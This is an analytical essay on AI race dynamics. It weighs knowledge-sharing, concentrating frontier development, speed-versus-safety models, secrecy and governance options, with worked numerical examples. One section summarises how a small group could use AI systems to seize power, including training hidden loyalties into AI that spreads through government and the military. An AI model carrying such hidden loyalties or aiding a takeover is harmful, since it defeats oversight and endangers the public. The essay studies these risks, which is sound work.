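Gooen and Shovelain's model advises a project to release as little capability research as possible, whereas Stafford and Trager's sometimes advises a leader to release a steady supply. The models disagree because they make different assumptions:

| Question | Gooen and Shovelain | Stafford and Trager |
|---|---|---|
| What do other developers do with the knowledge? | Continue at the same rate from a more advanced position | Stop their own research in return |
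| Who receives it? | Anyone who might build an AGI | One rival that has made an agreement |
| How does research by different groups combine? | It adds up | A laggard mostly repeats what the leader has done |
| Where does the danger come from? | AGI arriving before safety research finishes | Accidents during ordinary research, and losing the race |

The last row matters most for AGI. Stafford and Trager's model assumes that transformative AI benefits the winner and never acts against its owner, and that neither state can invest in safety. The knowledge-sharing bargain reduces accidents because only one state does research, but it barely delays the breakthrough. With a lead of two discoveries, the breakthrough arrives after an average of 25 periods under the bargain and about 23.5 in a race. If safety research needs another 50 periods, sharing knowledge reduces accidents before the breakthrough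 but does almost nothing to make the transformative AI itself safer.

Sharing could do more if it removed a rival whose work really was adding to the total. Suppose 200 units of capability research remain, and developers together complete 10 a year, so that AGI is 20 years away. One developer offers a rival, which does 4 of those 10 units, a result worth 20 units if the rival stops its own research. Assume the worst about secrecy, so that everyone else gets the result too:

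| What the developer does | Years until any AGI is possible |
|---|---|
| Keeps the result from everyone and doesn't use it | 20 |
| Publishes it and asks for nothing | 18 |
| Shares it, and the rival stops | 30 |
| Shares it, and the rival cheats | 18 |

On average, the offer delays AGI if the rival has more than a one-in-six chance of keeping its promise. This threshold is low, but it applies only to a rival that does a large share of the research and will accept a binding limit. If the rival does only 1 of the 10 units of research, AGI still arrives in 20 years even if the rival keeps its promise, so the developer gains no delay and risks AGI arriving two years sooner. Gan's result that full and immediate publication would slow a race also depends on how rivals respond.

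The published conditions of the 2026 access programmes cover identity, security and permitted uses. They don't require a competitor to stop its research, so the programmes are not bargains of this kind. A safety team that posts a capability finding online also receives no promise in return, so the leakage limit still applies to it. Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety methods than to openness about capabilities, and a rival can use a safety method whether or not it agrees to slow down.

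## Arguments for and against concentrating development in few hands

Adding teams usually increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, and adding labs did the same in Gan's model. One response is to let fewer organisations develop frontier AI, but people who propose this can mean very different things.

Development could become concentrated through mergers. If five equally advanced firms became two, each would have fewer rivals, but the two might still be equally advanced. One developer could also get so far ahead that no other affected its speed, even if many stayed in business. Or a government, alone or with allies, could take over frontier development and forbid it elsewhere in its territory. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and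 the Triple Risk of an AI Race*), which would be a single project, but one intended to win a race.

The market may not produce any of these by itself. Some scholars think AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) points to the cost of training, scarce data and competition for talent, all of which favour large companies. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) disputes the natural monopoly view. If AI isn't a natural monopoly, a government that wants a single developer would have to create one and keep others out.

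### How a fixed budget moves from safety to speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom when it arrives. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

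A simpler example, which isn't theirs, shows how this can happen. Equal firms share a fixed budget, and a firm's chance of reaching AGI first is proportional to what it spends on speed. A firm that spent everything on safety would have a 65% chance of building an AGI that works. Each percentage point of its budget that it moves to speed lowers that chance by 0.65 points. The winner gains 100 if its AGI works, and a disaster costs every firm 100. When no firm can do better by changing only its own budget, the results are:

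| Firms | Share of budget spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Value to a firm of reaching AGI first | Value to it if a rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 48% | 4 | −48 |
| 3 | 25% | 51% | −2.5 | −51 |
| 5 | 29% | 54% | −7 | −54 |
| 10 | 31% | 55% | −10 | −55 |

A firm gains more from speed when it has more rivals. If one of two equal firms increases its speed by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5% of its previous value, compared with about 0.9% for one of ten. Because the example leaves out impatience, a firm with no rivals would spend almost nothing on speed, and the chance of disaster would be 35%. Going from two firms to one therefore reduces the risk much more than going from ten to two.

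The fourth column illustrates what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size, the number of firms above which a firm expects to lose by achieving AGI, rather than gain, but races anyway. In the example, the change comes between two and three firms. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. With five firms, reaching AGI is worth −7, but letting a rival reach it is worth −54.

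*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and finds a similar "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to deploy as fast as possible at an expected loss. Similar pressure may explain why developers race while asking others to restrain them. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in a blog post, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. The article appeared six days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. But such statements are weak evidence for the model, because a company might also want rules that would burden its competitors more than itself.

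Firms in the 2026 model can sometimes benefit from committing to go slower, provided their rivals believe them. In the example, if one of two firms commits to limiting its spending on speed to 10% of its budget, the other's best response is to cut its own from 20% to about 15%. The chance of disaster falls from 48% to 44%, and both firms are better off, though the one that made no commitment gains more.

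In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom reverses at the critical market size. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work. In a crowded market, they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger if there are ten firms but increase it if there are two. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Governments would first need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size, which nobody has measured.

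A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached a different conclusion. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity are stable, so a merger of two careful companies does nothing about a third that takes more risks. In both models, having no rival is safer than having one, but the models differ on whether going from five companies to two, a much more practical step, makes development safer.

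In the 2026 model, speed and safety draw on the same resources, so any gain in one reduces the other. RLHF is a counterexample because it made chatbots both better behaved and more useful. In the example above, an AGI also counts as a success whenever it works as its owner intends, even if the owner wants to overthrow a government.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

A developer with a long lead could in principle stop development and finish its safety research before anyone caught up. By Amodei's figures, merging all the American companies would increase the lead from a few months to perhaps a year, because the nearest rivals would then be Chinese. That is enough time to repair security flaws or repeat some tests, but not for the many years of work that Lifland expects.

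Even a sufficient lead helps only if the rival lets the leader use it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines this by modeling a race between two states that learn about a technology in three stages. A state that reaches the third stage can deploy the technology safely and win. Before then, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second stage, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The leader starts at the second stage and the rival at the first.

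In the charts in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each state has a 25% chance of advancing a stage in each period. The laggard's technology fails harmlessly half the time. At the second stage, the most powerful version fails harmlessly only 5% of the time. The weaker version fails harmlessly half the time and causes a disaster 5% of the time. Suppose that the most powerful version available to either state has a 22% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster costs each state 1, and losing the race costs 0.3 if the rivals are moderately hostile or 0.6 if they are very hostile. Solving the model gives:

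| | Moderately hostile | Very hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard's expected loss if both states wait | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Laggard's expected loss if it gambles once, then waits | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Chance of disaster when one state leads | 4% | 23.5% |
| Chance of disaster when both are at the second stage | 9% | 23.1% |

If the laggard is moderately hostile, it prefers to wait, so the leader can also wait until it has mastered the technology or the laggard catches up. In this case, the lead cuts the risk by more than half. But a very hostile laggard prefers to gamble, and the leader, knowing this, deploys its most powerful version at once to win before the laggard can try. The risk is then slightly higher than it would be if the states were level.

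The lead becomes useful again if the laggard's technology is so poor that it gives up, because gambling has little chance of success. Concentration therefore works best when it produces an overwhelming lead, or when the losers don't much fear the winner. A merger that puts one country a few months further ahead of a hostile rival may meet neither condition. The model also assumes that a disaster is worse than losing, and a government that thought otherwise would be even harder to deter.

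The leader must also choose to use its lead to improve safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes such restraint harder. A government project founded to beat China would be under pressure to use any spare months to get further ahead.

### Keeping discoveries inside one organisation

A single project could stop publishing capability findings, and its staff would have no American competitor to take them to. This would limit the spread of findings more than the restricted releases of 2026, which left the rival companies in place.

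Past cases are some reason to doubt that secrets would last. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, recount how Google published the transformer design in 2017 and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. OpenAI was more secretive about its first reasoning model, o1, released in September 2024. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later. Rivals also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese companies.

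Most of these leaks depended on a public product or paper. A project that released nothing would prevent them, but the public would get nothing from its work. Some technology has stayed exclusive for decades, including stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because the lead in those technologies depends on factories and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a document. But training frontier models also requires data centres, so a thief who stole only the methods would still need a great many chips, though one who stole a finished model would need far fewer.

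Concentrating development in one project could raise or lower the risk from theft. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of losing its best model to spies in a given year. If the thefts are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one company loses its model. One project with the same 10% risk would be much safer, and a government could guard it better than companies guard themselves. But every foreign intelligence service would focus on it, and a successful thief would get the combined work of all five companies.

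Secrecy also does less for safety than it seems to. If the project itself builds the AGI, any capability finding its safety team makes is already available to the builder, even if nothing leaks outside the project. Secrecy gives the project more time before others catch up, but its own capability research can still finish before its safety research.

### Who controls the only powerful AI

The main argument against a single developer is about what its leaders could do if the AI worked. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions.

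*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains how a small group might use AI to seize power. Today, leaders who want to seize power need the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems can do these people's jobs, leaders no longer need their cooperation. The paper identifies three dangers. An organisation could openly build AI systems that obey its head. Somebody could train a hidden loyalty into systems that later spread through the government and army. Or a few people could have sole access to capabilities useful for a coup, such as planning, hacking and weapons design.

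Concentrating development in few hands increases the danger of a coup. With several developers at a similar level, a company that tried to take over would face opponents with comparable AI, and outsiders could use one company's system to look for hidden loyalties in another's. With a single project, people would have to rely on courts, legislators and the project's own staff to stop a takeover, and they might not understand what the AI was doing. A coup is still possible with several developers, because one might pull ahead or a government might use all of their systems.

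Whether the risk of somebody seizing power outweighs the benefits of concentrating development depends on probabilities and harms that people can only guess. Suppose having one project instead of five companies would lower the chance of an uncontrolled AI disaster from 20% to 15%, but raise the chance that somebody seizes power from 2% to 10%. The single project would then be better only if a seizure of power was less than five-eighths as bad as the disaster. Somebody who thinks a disaster would kill everyone, and that most dictatorships eventually end, might accept that trade. But an AI-backed dictatorship might not end, because it wouldn't depend on human soldiers and AI systems could keep following its leader's instructions indefinitely after the leader died.

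In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought weighed the overall case for centralising development. It expected a single project to end the race among Western companies, but thought the effects on the race with China and on security were unclear. It saw the concentration of power as the clearest drawback. Its best guess, held with little confidence, was that centralising would probably do more harm than good. It recommended improving the governance of whichever arrangement came about instead of pushing for a single project.

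### One approach to safety or several

Suppose three labs each have a different safety method, each method has a 50% chance of working on an AGI, and their chances are independent. What happens depends on whether the labs find out which method works in time:

| Arrangement | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| One project uses one method | 50% |
| Three labs build AGI, each with its own method, and any failure is a disaster | 12.5% |
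| Three labs test their methods first, and all adopt one that works | 87.5% |
| One project funds three separate teams and adopts a method that works | 87.5% |

Variety helps during research but is a liability at deployment. People who argue for many labs usually assume the situation in the third row, while those who argue for one lab usually assume that many labs would end up in the second. A single project could get the benefit of variety by funding competing teams, as the last row shows. But its managers might cut the teams they disagreed with, and the researchers on those teams would have nowhere else to go.

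Quirke and colleagues defend variety on general grounds, citing a theorem by Hong and Page that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. They propose replacing large general models with many specialised ones and having independent "judge" models assess the answers. Most of the team work at Martian, which builds systems that direct questions to different models, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their evidence also concerns today's products, and does little to show whether five labs are more likely than one to discover how to align an AGI.

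Having several labs doesn't guarantee several approaches, because frontier developers hire from the same pool of people and train similar kinds of model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike. Competition between similar labs is therefore a particular concern, since they may rush to deploy while overlooking the same risks. In the paper's model, competition can also cause the opposite problem, where firms wait for a rival to deploy first so that they can learn from its mistakes, and too few enter the market.

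### Whether the United States and China are racing

A single Western project would still face competition from China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that hopes for an international treaty on safety were "fanciful". RAND, a research institute, modelled two states deciding whether to accelerate towards AGI. The results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration because states expect advantages from being first. If so, merging Western companies would change who is racing without ending the race.

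Arbel and Tokson reply that the contest isn't a race, because it has no finish line. The United States won the race to the Moon when it landed there, but military AI will keep improving, and the leading country at any moment gets a temporary advantage that its rival soon copies. To win permanently, the leader would have to use that advantage to conquer or disable its rival, and politicians who talk about winning rarely propose that. In business, too, customers switch easily between models and don't always want the most capable one.

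The weak point in this argument is that AI systems may speed up AI research. Suppose one country is three months ahead when its systems start to make progress ten times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old rate. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent a permanent lead. They may be right, but even a temporary lead would be decisive if it lasted long enough for the leader to do something irreversible.

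Two countries can also race without a real finish line if both believe there is one. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge this, and warn that talk of a race could start one, as each country takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent. Rendall and colleagues think that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but that a secret American project under military guard might change that. They add that AI capabilities can't be counted like missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength or fear that the other was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Some analysts they cite think even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise those weapons, but a government that feared this might still strike early in a crisis.

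Another RAND publication divides the AI "race" into five contests: reaching AGI, gaining military power from AI, adopting AI across the economy, dominating the global market for AI systems, and managing AI's risks. A country can be ahead in one and behind in another. A single secret AGI project would mainly help with the first two, and might slow adoption by keeping the best models from businesses.

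When one country races to build AI, whether its rival should race too depends on how bad the rival thinks losing would be compared with a disaster. Suppose China will race regardless, and the chance of disaster is 40% if the United States races too and 25% if it holds back. If there is no disaster, each country is equally likely to win when both race, and China wins when the United States holds back. Racing is then better for the United States only if a Chinese victory is more than a third as bad as a disaster. Otherwise, the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects that label.

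If leads are temporary, as Arbel and Tokson claim, a Chinese victory would be less harmful, which weakens the case for racing. Rendall and colleagues' claim that a race endangers human control of AI also weakens it, because it makes the risk of losing control larger relative to the risk of a Chinese victory. Someone who thinks the first country to build AGI would rule the world indefinitely will reject Arbel and Tokson's claim. They could still accept Rendall and colleagues' claim, since a country that lost control of its AGI wouldn't rule the world.

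### Arrangements that keep some competition

Several proposals try to reduce haste without putting one group in charge.

Companies could compete on products but share safety research. In the earlier example, suppose shared research raises the starting chance that an AGI works from 65% to 75% for every firm. With five firms, the chance of disaster falls from 54% to 46%, slightly lower than the 48% from merging the five into two without sharing. The comparison depends on how much the research helps, and a method that also made every firm faster would have a drawback that the example doesn't count. In the United States, competition law may also discourage such sharing. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, recommends that the government explain when AI companies may coordinate on safety and how much concentration it will accept.

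Outside auditors with access to rival firms could make a firm's promise to slow down believable. They could also search AI systems for hidden loyalties, which a company's own managers might have put there. However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying AGI research slows a race during development but makes it less stable at the end, when one side may try to break away. It favours making developers legally liable for harm, provided the rules are well designed. Liability could not be enforced if the harm destroyed the courts, but it could still deter the carelessness that leads to both smaller and larger accidents.

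A government could also run its own cautious project alongside private ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can help in some circumstances, and the Harris School of Public Policy says that Switzerland is advancing a similar model. The example suggests that the benefit depends on whether the project replaces a private firm or adds a competitor. Suppose the project spends 10% of its budget on speed. If it replaces one of three firms, the other two reduce their spending on speed from 25% to 22%, and the chance of disaster falls from 51% to 48%. If it joins two existing firms, the added competition leads them to increase theirs from 20% to 22%, and the chance of disaster stays at about 48%.

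The most far-reaching option is a jointly governed project, in which several countries would develop AGI together. No government could order a dangerous training run or a new use of the system without the others' approval. This partly answers the objection about seizing power, since a would-be dictator would need accomplices in several governments. If China took part, the project would also end the most important remaining race. If only Western countries took part, China would have much the same reasons to worry as with an American project. Shared control would also slow decisions, which is useful when deciding whether to train a stronger model but dangerous when responding to an attack.

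Some of these arrangements would also be easier to undo than others. Companies can start sharing safety research or admitting auditors now, and stop if it goes badly. A government that has merged its AI companies could split them again only while it still controlled the merged project. That favours trying the looser arrangements first, unless AGI is so close that there would be no time to set up a joint project afterwards.
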